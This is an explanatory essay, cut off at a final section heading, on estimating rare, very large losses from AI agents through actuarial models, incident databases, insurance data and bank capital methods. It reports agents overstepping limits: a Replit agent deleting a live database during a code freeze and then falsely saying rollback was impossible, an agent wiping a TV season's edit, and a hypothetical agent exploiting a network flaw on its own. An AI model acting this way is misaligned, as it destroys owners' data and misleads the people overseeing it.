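# Estimating rare, very large losses from AI agents with almost no incident history

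## What a tail loss is and what an empty record can show

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or paying invoices, with little human review of each step. Most of its mistakes cost little. A tail loss is a loss so large that it appears rarely or never in the available record. Banks, insurers and nuclear operators have long had to plan for such losses. Planning is harder for agents because organisations have used them widely for only a short time and hardly any of the large failures have a published cost.

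In a well-known failure in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent during a code freeze, when nothing in the running system was supposed to change. The agent then sent Lemkin a false message that he could not roll the database back, Fortune (2025) reported, and he recovered the data by hand. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the deletion as Incident 1152 and includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) among its reports. Fortune did not give a dollar figure for the loss.

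In a worse case from October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a competition show, weeks before release. The backup had failed too, so the makers had to re-edit the whole season from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. If the reports are right, the two agents did much the same thing, and the state of the backups accounts for most of the difference in cost. What might the worst year cost a firm that gives an agent access to its systems?

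The firm using the agent needs an estimate of tail losses because it usually bears them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning the knock-on losses from a fault. The firm has to decide whether the agent may write to live systems and which actions a person should approve first. Xu and colleagues count automation as acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk combined. A firm can't make that comparison without some estimate of its losses in bad years.

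Insurers have to set a price and a maximum payout, or refuse the risk. Losses caused by AI are hard to price because insurers have relatively little claims history for them, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some insurers may well refuse to cover them. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking US state regulators for permission to use three standard generative AI exclusions in liability policies.

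Financial regulators worry about many agents failing together. Trading agents could respond to a shock in the same way and amplify it. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reported in October that the Bank had discussed AI turmoil as a scenario for its next system-wide stress test but had not decided anything.

### Frequency and severity

A year's loss depends on how often things go wrong and on how much each failure costs. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define AI risk in the same two parts, as the likelihood of events combined with the potential severity of their outcomes. The standard way to put the parts together is the compound Poisson model. Let N be the number of loss events in a year, and X_1, X_2 and so on their sizes. The year's total is

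L = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_N

and L is zero when N is zero. N is random and so are the sizes. N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate of lambda per year. The chance of a year with no event at all is e^(−lambda), and the average yearly loss is lambda times the average size of a loss.

The average yearly loss doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose an agent that sorts customer emails makes an average of 100 mistakes a year at $600 each, while an agent that maintains a database makes an average of one mistake a century at $6 million. Both lose an average of $60,000 a year. If each agent's mistakes always cost the same amount, the standard deviation of its yearly loss (the typical distance from the average) is the cost of one mistake multiplied by the square root of lambda, the average number of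 mistakes per year. That is $6,000 for the email agent and $600,000 for the database agent. The email agent's owner can estimate its average yearly loss within a few months. The database agent has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes in its first ten years, after which its owner might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is safe.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from this model to analyze catastrophic AI risk. In its basic form, the rate of events is constant and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. They stress that the analyst must first be able to specify that distribution, which requires knowing something about what could go wrong.

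Agents make all of this harder. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the technology, the safeguards and the rules keep changing, that public data on insured losses are scarce, and that many customers depend on the same few model providers and cloud services. It also treats autonomy as a factor that raises frequency and severity together. That seems right, because removing the approval step from a payment agent lets more wrong payments go out and lets a bad run last longer before anybody notices. Past figures from a closely supervised deployment (one organisation's use of an agent for a defined job, with given permissions and volume) are therefore a poor guide to an unsupervised one.

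### Value at risk, expected shortfall and return period

Suppose a firm runs such a model for 1,000 simulated years. It gets 900 years with no loss, 80 with a loss of $100,000, 16 with a loss of $2 million and 4 with a loss of $40 million. The average loss is $200,000 a year, although no simulated year had a loss of that size.

Value at risk is the loss that a year's total has only a stated small probability of exceeding. In the simulated example, value at risk at 1% is $2 million, because 20 of the thousand years cost at least that much and only 4 cost more. European insurers must meet a stricter level. The rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, requires them to hold capital equal to their value at risk at 99.5% confidence over one year, so an insurer should survive all but the worst year in 200. In the simulated example, that figure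 is also $2 million.

If the four worst years cost $400 million each instead of $40 million, value at risk stays the same at both levels, because it marks where the bad years begin and doesn't measure how bad they get.

Expected shortfall, also known as CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or another chosen share. The worst 1% of the simulated years are ten years, four with losses of $40 million each and six with losses of $2 million each, so expected shortfall is $17.2 million. If the four largest losses were $400 million each, it would be $161.2 million. This sensitivity to the size of the largest losses is the reason to prefer expected shortfall, and Xu and colleagues add a charge for it to their insurance premiums. But it is hard to estimate because it depends almost entirely on the years for which nobody has data.

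A return period is the average number of years between losses of at least a given size. For $40 million it is 1,000 divided by 4, or 250 years; for $2 million it is 50 years. A "250-year loss" has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and about a 4% chance of happening at least once in ten years. There is also a 37% chance that 250 years pass without one, so it is not the remote event recurring on schedule that people often imagine. Nobody will run today's agents for 250 years, so for them a return period is only another way of writing a yearly probability.

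### The Pareto tail

The simulation above took its loss sizes as given. In practice, someone has to choose a distribution for them, and that choice matters far more for the tail than for ordinary losses.

Carpenter and colleagues give the exponential distribution as one of the simplest cases. If losses average $30,000 and follow it, the chance that a loss exceeds $300,000 is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that one exceeds $3 million is e^(−100), which amounts to never. A Pareto tail behaves quite differently:

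P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^alpha, for x at or above x_m

Here x_m is the threshold at which the tail begins and alpha is the tail exponent. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. With x_m at $10,000 and alpha at 1.5, the average loss is $30,000, as in the first distribution, but 1 loss in 164 exceeds $300,000 and about 1 in 5,200 exceeds $3 million. This distribution produces losses of a hundred times the average often enough to ruin someone.

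The table keeps the threshold at $10,000 and varies alpha.

| Tail exponent alpha | How much rarer a loss ten times larger is | Mean loss | Loss that 1 in 200 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | $20,000 | $141,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $30,000 | $342,000 |
| 1 | 10 times | infinite | $2 million |
| 0.7 | 5 times | infinite | $19.4 million |

The mean of a Pareto tail is infinite when alpha is 1 or less. The mean is the sum, over all sizes, of each loss multiplied by its probability density, which is alpha × x_m^alpha / x^(alpha + 1). When alpha is above 1, the sum converges to alpha × x_m / (alpha − 1). When alpha equals 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add about $23,000 to the mean, as do losses between $100,000 and $1 million and every tenfold range above that, so the sum grows without limit. When alpha is below 1, each range adds more than the one before it.

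A firm's losses are always capped, either by its assets or by a policy limit, but the cap does not make the average usable. With alpha at 0.5 and the same threshold, a cap of $10 million gives a mean of about $620,000 per loss, and a cap of $10 billion gives about $20 million. The mean depends mostly on the cap and little on the loss record. If a firm averages its past losses under these conditions, the average will stay fairly steady for a while and then jump each time there is a loss larger than any before it.

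With so much riding on alpha, the natural step is to estimate it. Given n losses x_1 to x_n above the threshold, the usual (maximum likelihood) estimate is

alpha = n / (ln(x_1/x_m) + … + ln(x_n/x_m))

and its standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is about alpha divided by the square root of n. Suppose a firm has recorded five losses above $10,000: $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $200,000. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimate is 5/5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. Leave out the $200,000 loss and the estimate becomes 1.5. A single event decides whether the mean is finite.

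Converting alpha to a dollar figure magnifies the error. An exact 95% interval for alpha from those five losses runs from 0.29 to 1.81. At the upper end, 1 loss in 200 exceeds $187,000, while at the lower end, 1 in 200 exceeds about a trillion dollars. The second figure is absurd, but ruling it out takes knowledge from outside the five losses, such as the fact that the firm does not have a trillion dollars. More data would reduce the error slowly. When alpha is near 1, bringing its standard error down to 0.1 takes about 100 losses above the threshold, and no single deployment will stay in operation through that many.

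All this also assumes that losses follow a Pareto tail beyond the largest one seen. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which such extrapolation makes sense. A heavy tail does make the total for a very bad year easier to estimate, because a single huge loss dominates it. A formula for one loss then gives a fair approximation for the whole year, and banks have used this method.

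### What a clean record rules out

Most firms have no large losses on record, only a log of tasks that went well. That log is evidence, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much evidence it provides.

Suppose the agent has done n tasks without a failure, and each task independently has the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3 for small p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

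A million clean tasks therefore give a bound of 3 in a million. If the agent handles ten million tasks a year, that record is still compatible with 30 failures a year. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to 30, and the clean record alone gives no reason to prefer any particular value in between.

The rule also works for years. After two years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 1.5 events a year. To show with the same confidence that an event happens less than once in 200 years, a firm would need 600 years without one, or 600 similar deployments that each ran for a year without one.

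That last option assumes that tasks fail independently. Suppose the million tasks came in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and the tasks in a batch succeed or fail together because they share a template or a setting. The record then holds only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 batches. At ten million tasks a year, the firm could face 30 failed batches, or 30,000 failed tasks.

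Deployments that run on the same model have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues model an insurer whose whole portfolio can be hit by a common failure, such as a faulty model update, with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the average loss under a common failure and the ordinary average loss, rather than zero. If q is 1%, the ordinary loss is $1,000 and the common-failure loss is $100,000, the standard deviation stays near $9,850 per policy, whether the insurer has ten thousand policies or ten million. For the same reason, six hundred clean deployments of one model may be little more evidence than one clean year for that model.

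The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. After the 2025 deletion, Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases and improved its rollback systems. Those changes should make a repeat less likely, but they also mean that the record from before July 2025 describes a different product. Strictly, the count of clean tasks starts again at zero. Model updates and new permissions also reset the count, usually with less publicity. Attackers complicate the estimate further because they choose the tasks. Handling a million honest invoices safely provides almost no evidence about how the agent will handle one written to deceive it.

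Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only the frequency of failures. Thirty failures a year could be thirty misfiled receipts or thirty emptied accounts. In the compound Poisson model, the upper bound on the average yearly loss is 30 times the average size of a loss. If alpha is 1 or less, that average size is infinite, so the bound on frequency puts no limit on the average yearly loss.

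### Few data, unknown distributions and unlisted events

Touzet and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty about AI risk to incomplete knowledge and name the lack of historical data as one cause. A shortage of data is distinct from two worse problems, which need different remedies.

If a firm knows the form of the distribution but not its parameters, its only problem is a lack of data. The five losses above are an example, assuming a Pareto tail. The interval for alpha was very wide, but it correctly reflected the uncertainty, and more losses would narrow it at a known rate.

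Often the form of the distribution is unknown as well. One alternative to the Pareto tail with a threshold of $10,000 and an alpha of 1.5 is a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm follows a bell curve) for the amount by which a loss exceeds $10,000. One can choose the lognormal so that under both curves half of all losses are below $15,900 and 90% are below $46,400. A few dozen losses would seldom be enough to distinguish the two. Yet 1 in 1,000 losses exceeds about $490,000 under the lognormal and $1 million under the Pareto, and 1 in 100,000 exceeds about $2.6 million under the lognormal and $21.5 million under the Pareto. The standard error from either fit doesn't include this difference, because it is calculated as if that fit's curve were correct. This is close to the situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but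 cannot assign probabilities to them.

Losses may also come from events that nobody has identified. Carpenter and colleagues call this "radical uncertainty", after the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, and think it is a deeper obstacle for advanced AI than Knightian uncertainty. A probability distribution doesn't help, because nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't identified. The researchers also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

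Cyber insurance gives a small example. Most policies cover losses from a specific security event, such as an intrusion or data theft by an employee. Claims Journal describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset, so the event doesn't fit neatly into the categories that insurers spent years defining. An analyst who estimated agent losses from those categories could have had excellent data on every one and still missed this kind of loss.

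Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The network agent was in the last group until somebody thought of it. An underwriter can now at least argue about its probability and cost, although describing it did not reveal how likely it is.

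## The public record of AI incidents

Anyone trying to price such an event will probably begin with the failures already on record. Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, which now hold thousands of entries. These lists give a fair idea of what kinds of failure occur, but it is much harder to estimate frequency or severity from them.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database depends on press coverage and voluntary submissions, so its count is a minimum. Its numbering rose from 1152, the Replit deletion, to 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), an increase of 466 in a year. The database added 101 incident numbers in August to October 2025 and 148 in May to July 2026. But some events in the earlier batch had surfaced late, as Atherton (2025) noted in *AI Incident Roundup*, so the number added in a quarter doesn't necessarily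 reflect how many incidents occurred in it.

The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event. It lists about 16,379 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could have led to harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's reports for actual harm, merged duplicates, and added the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Depending on the source and the definition, an analyst can start from about 1,600 events or about 16,000.

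None of these incident counts is accompanied by a measure of how much AI is used. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but the number of articles about AI is a poor proxy for the number of tasks that agents carry out.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker annotates incidents from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two together would count many events twice. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 export with 1,498 incidents. The largest group, 567, involves malicious actors, while 314 are failures or limitations of the AI system itself. Each incident has 30 ratings, because the tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for each of ten kinds of harm, including financial harm and property damage.

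The 45,000 values are positions on an ordered scale, such as one from minor to severe, rather than dollar amounts. Giudici and colleagues explain that incident collections use such scales because exact figures are often missing or unreliable. A scale like this can rank a deleted database above a misfiled receipt, but it can't show how many times larger the loss was. The Pareto estimator needs that information because it uses the ratio of each loss to a threshold.

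Near misses are also mostly absent from the public record. If an agent deletes a live database and the backup works, the firm loses an afternoon of work and the press doesn't hear about it. A count of these harmless deletions would be very useful, because the firm could multiply their rate by the chance that a backup fails to estimate how often to expect an expensive one. NASA runs a voluntary, confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US standards agency NIST set up something similar for AI.

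### Lawsuits, and how few involve deployers

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 for an insurance audience, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) were misinformation or deepfakes, and that 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models.

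Sorting by kind of harm does not isolate firms that deploy AI, but it suggests that they account for few of the cases. Only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits fall outside the two dominant categories. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, wrote that insurance brokers' deployer clients "barely register in the data yet". A severity curve fitted to these lawsuits would mostly describe the cost to developers of training on other people's books, which is not a risk faced by a firm that lets an agent pay its invoices.

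Lawsuit counts also vary widely with the definition. In the litigation database that RAND used, Trout and colleagues found 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 that involved generative AI or similar systems. They also cite a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. US generative AI lawsuits grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a figure from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). That growth started from a tiny base, because few people used generative AI in 2021.

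Court documents may not identify the type of AI involved. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, about 40% of the technologies in dispute are systems that the opinions describe as containing AI without specifying what kind. Generative AI makes up about 13%.

One of the few dollar figures available is a $4 million median for damages in settled AI lawsuits, which comes from the insurance technology company Testudo, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025). A median gives very little information about the tail. This one fits a Pareto curve with an alpha of 1.5, under which 1 case in 200 exceeds $86 million, as well as it fits one with an alpha of 0.7, under which 1 in 200 exceeds $2.9 billion. The figure also excludes open cases, and large cases may well take longer to settle.

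### The incident-to-usage index

The usual measure of car safety is deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a comparable measure for frontier AI from public data for 2023 to 2025. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and carried out the analysis. The company gains if insurers see AI as insurable, though it also gains if businesses worry enough to buy cover.

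The incident side combines four series:

- generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures for content notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits from the litigation database

The researchers divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. They did the same for usage, using monthly Gemini users, weekly ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed (the pieces of text that models read and write) and business spending on model access. They counted business spending twice because the other four series mostly measure consumers.

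By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times. That is growth of about 94% and 339% a year, which the report rounds to 100% and 350%. Dividing 3.77 by 19.26 gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. If the index is right, a firm whose use grew at the average pace still had almost four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023.

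Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing one series at a time and recalculating. The table gives the highest and lowest results for each index.

| Series removed | Incident index, 2025 (2023 = 1) | Usage index, 2025 (2023 = 1) | Incidents per unit of use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 19.26 | 19.6% of 2023 level |
| OpenAI disclosures | 2.54 | 19.26 | 13.2% |
| AI Incident Database | 5.94 | 19.26 | 30.9% |
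| Gemini users | 3.77 | 15.13 | 24.9% |
| ChatGPT users | 3.77 | 33.58 | 11.2% |

The ratio fell every time. The researchers then removed two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, they left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own disclosures remained. The incident index was then 145.8 times its 2023 level, which they attributed to gaps in the 2023 data.

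Those gaps seem to affect the other results as well. Removing one of four series from a simple average can raise the average by at most a third, which would lift the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. The table lists 5.94, so some of the increase must come from how the calculation handles missing years.

The bigger weakness is that removing series one by one can't expose an error they all share. Suppose the public heard of 10% of incidents in 2023 and only 2% in 2025. The true ratio would then have stayed almost flat, but every version of the index would still show a steep fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database has grown as failures became routine, and that it far outweighs the extra reports from growing media attention. The company figures are biased in the other direction, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations and because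 the figures include harm the company prevented.

The report's best-matched comparison uses only OpenAI data. The company's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection may explain part of the difference, but the smaller decline is a reason not to assume a 56% annual decline when setting a premium.

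Trout and colleagues infer only the direction of the trend from three yearly data points, and they note that most of the incidents affect consumers, while they are concerned with business agents. They also say that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses, both of which a tail estimate needs.

### Are the worst losses growing?

The same report argues that incidents per use are falling but the worst incidents are getting more expensive. Its 2022 example is Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy its chatbot invented. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026 the report points to wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. It also presents experimental evidence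 that models' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability.

The direction is plausible, but the cases are weak evidence for it. They are illustrations, and Air Canada's refund was a famous loss in 2022 but not necessarily a large one. The later amounts are alleged or expected. All the cases involve false output from chatbots or search, and none involves an agent with access to a firm's accounts.

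The largest loss in a sample tends to rise with the number of losses, even if nothing else changes. Under a Pareto tail, multiplying the number of losses by k multiplies the typical largest loss by k^(1/alpha). With the index's 3.77-fold rise in incidents and an alpha of 1.25, the typical largest loss would almost triple without incidents becoming more dangerous. Showing that the tail itself is getting heavier would require the sizes of many losses from each year, which the public record doesn't contain.

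### Losses that never reach the record

Companies seldom report their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI, and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a $3 million mistake at a very large company may not qualify. In 67% of system failures, the companies had warned of the relevant type of risk, but often in general terms. Only 1% of incidents led to a revised disclosure that mentioned the incident. Under EU law, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, so outsiders will still lack this information.

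Sometimes the firm doesn't know about a failure either. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing, so the firm may find the damage months later or never.

Large losses probably reach the press more often than small ones, so under-reporting probably distorts the shape of the tail as well as lowering the measured frequency. If a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public, the chance of publicity grows as x^0.3, where x is the size of the loss, and a true alpha of 1.25 appears in the public data as 0.95. The mean would then appear infinite when it is actually finite. Confidential settlements make the tail look lighter than it is, because they remove large losses from the public data. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI agents.

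AI losses are hard to find in insurers' claims files, which should otherwise be a better source because insurers know what they paid. Most policies were written before agents existed and neither include nor exclude them, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026 was silent. RAND likewise found that the largest group of insurers had taken no position on AI. According to Hinton, RAND's view is that silence keeps coverage possible and makes disputes more likely.

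Insurers record a loss under such a policy as the type of loss the policy was written to cover. The cyber insurer Coalition reviewed nearly 200 of its claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that 5% of the web privacy claims cited chatbots, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. The plaintiffs used a 1969 Florida law to allege that chatbot providers had intercepted their conversations without consent. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that AI claims have also begun to appear under lawyers' professional liability policies. Other losses fall on technology or directors' liability policies while developers, integrators and users dispute who was at fault, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

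So an insurer could already have paid for several agent failures without labelling any of the claims "AI". Coalition's exercise shows that an insurer can recover some of this history by rereading old files, but the work is slow and succeeds only where somebody wrote down what the software did.

### How the record ages

Even a complete record would go out of date quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year, so the newest agents in a three-year record could handle tasks about a thousand times as long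 as the oldest ones could.

Suppose an insurer halves the weight of an incident for every doubling since it happened. If incidents arrive at a steady rate, three years of them carry the same total weight as 5.2 months of current ones, and going back thirty years would add almost nothing. Waiting to collect more data, the usual remedy when data is thin, therefore largely fails, because old incidents lose weight about as fast as new ones arrive.

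Halving is arbitrary, and for some losses it is surely too large a reduction. Task length measures what a model can do, but the cost of a deleted database depends on the data and the backups, which have not changed a thousandfold. A deletion in 2025 is therefore still useful evidence of what a deletion costs, but much weaker evidence of how often deletions will happen or what an agent might do in a week of unsupervised work that no 2025 agent could have sustained.

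The dates are uncertain too. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found no source that gave the date when the harm began, so they used the date under which a database listed the event. New models come out so often that a failure can be attributed to the wrong generation if its date is off by a few months.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November report in Futurism.

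It is unclear whether the Binance hack should count as a $6.3 billion AI loss. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the attackers used long-established methods, and Binance's tool gave them an additional way in.

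An analyst could reasonably record the theft in several ways. If it would have failed without the tool, the whole $6.3 billion counts as an AI loss. But it might equally have failed without the sham interviews, in which case the whole amount also counts as a recruitment loss. If the attackers had another route ready, the tool added nothing and the AI loss is zero. The analyst could also split the amount by percentages, but there is no agreed method for choosing them.

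Incident databases can mislabel who deployed an AI system. In a case where hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. An analyst who relied on those labels would miscount the deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues noticed this and reassigned the roles using the definitions in the EU's AI Act.

The size of a loss also depends on how much the victim has to lose. The thieves could take $6.3 billion because the exchange held at least that much. A manufacturer with $50 million in the bank could suffer the same sequence of events and lose less than a hundredth as much. That firm can learn from the theft how an attack can work, but the amount stolen is very little help in estimating how severe its own loss would be.

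### What one loss does to the fit

In an invented set of 20 losses above $1 million, alpha is 1.25, so the natural logarithms of the losses' ratios to the threshold add up to 20/1.25, or 16. The Binance theft is 6,300 times the threshold, so including it adds 8.75 to that sum and lowers alpha to 21/24.75, or about 0.85.

| | 20 losses | With the $6.3 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent alpha | 1.25 | 0.85 |
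| Mean loss | $5 million | infinite |
| Loss that 1 in 200 exceeds | $69 million | $515 million |
| Loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | $251 million | $3.4 billion |

The original 20 losses had never ruled out an infinite mean, since their 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.76 to 1.85.

Even if the analyst attributes only a tenth of the theft to AI, or $630 million, alpha is 0.94 and the mean is still infinite. The estimator uses logarithms, so dividing a loss by ten reduces the sum by only 2.3. To bring alpha back to 1, the share attributed to AI would have to fall to about $148 million, or 2.4% of the theft. Unless AI's part can be shown to be that small, whether the mean is finite depends on whether the hijacked tool's role makes the theft an AI loss.

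There is a good case for leaving the theft out. Under the original curve, the chance that a set of 21 losses contains one this large is about 1 in 2,700. Even under the new curve, which the theft helped to shape, the chance is only about 1 in 80. That suggests the theft belongs to a different population, that of state-backed attacks on companies that hold billions in transferable assets. But analysts who drop every loss that looks too large for the curve will always end up with a reassuring curve. The analyst should decide based on whether the deployment in question could suffer such a loss, and should do so before seeing how the choice changes alpha.

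The choice between the two curves matters far less to an insurer that caps its payments. With a limit of $10 million per loss, the average payment is $2.8 million under the first curve and $3.8 million under the second, so the premium would have to rise by a little over a third. The insured firm bears the rest of the loss and still has to decide which curve it believes.

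## How banks estimated once-in-a-thousand-year operational losses

Large banks have faced the same choice of curve in estimating their losses from errors, frauds and lawsuits, known as operational losses, and the capital they had to hold depended on that choice. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition covers fines and legal settlements, but not losses from bad strategy or a damaged reputation. It would also cover a wrong payment by a bank's AI agent.

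Basel II, the Basel Committee's 2004 capital rules, gave banks three ways to set capital for operational losses (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*). A bank could hold 15% of its average annual gross income, apply a different percentage to each line of business, or use its own model under the advanced measurement approach (AMA), which US regulators required of large banks. The model had to estimate value at risk at 99.9% over one year, so that capital would cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Banks with a choice had a reason to prefer the AMA, because the typical bank using it held capital of only 10.8% of gross income, according to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of its guidelines for these models.

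Many banks had to estimate the worst year in a thousand from no more than 10 or 15 years of loss data. The rules therefore required four inputs: the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios drawn up by experts, and indicators of the business environment and internal controls.

### How one loss sets the capital

Most banks used the loss distribution approach, another name for the compound Poisson model. A bank sorted its losses into groups by type and line of business, fitted a frequency and a severity distribution to each group, and simulated many years of losses. For a group with a heavy tail, a short formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulation and makes it easier to see where that answer comes from.

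Let lambda be the average number of losses a year above a threshold x_m, and let their sizes follow a Pareto tail with exponent alpha. One loss exceeds a large amount x with probability (x_m/x)^alpha, so the number of losses above x averages lambda × (x_m/x)^alpha a year. When that number is small, it is also very nearly the chance that at least one loss exceeds x. And because one huge loss dominates a very bad year when the tail is heavy, that is also nearly the chance that the year's total L exceeds x:

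P(L > x) ≈ lambda × (x_m/x)^alpha

Value at risk at confidence level q is the x for which this chance equals 1 − q. Solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

VaR = x_m × (lambda/(1 − q))^(1/alpha)

A bank with 25 losses a year above $100,000 would have 25,000 of them in a thousand years, and the formula gives the size that one of those exceeds on average. That size is about $460 million if alpha is 1.2 and $2.5 billion if alpha is 1.0. With alpha at 1.2, the year's other losses add about $15 million on average, so leaving them out changes the estimate little. Ames and colleagues likewise conclude that operational risk capital is in effect sized to cover the single worst case.

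This bank has 100 losses in four years. If those losses give an estimate of 1.2 for alpha, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 1.45, and the corresponding capital falls from $3.2 billion at an alpha of 0.98 to $110 million at 1.45. Even if the bank knew that alpha was either 1.0 or 1.2 and picked the value closer to its estimate, it would be wrong about 18% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 325 losses, or 13 years of data.

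The errors don't cancel out either. Suppose the true alpha is 1.2, which requires $460 million in capital. A bank that estimates alpha 0.12 too low sets capital at $1.18 billion, and one that estimates it 0.12 too high sets capital at $215 million, for an average of about $700 million. So across many banks the method would tend to set capital too high on average, even though many individual banks would hold far too little.

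Real loss records contained fewer very large losses than this example suggests. In a 2008 data collection, 41 banks reported almost 115,000 losses of €20,000 or more over three years, but fewer than 40 above €100 million. The seven Japanese banks together reported 11 losses of €5 million or more.

### Borrowing other banks' losses

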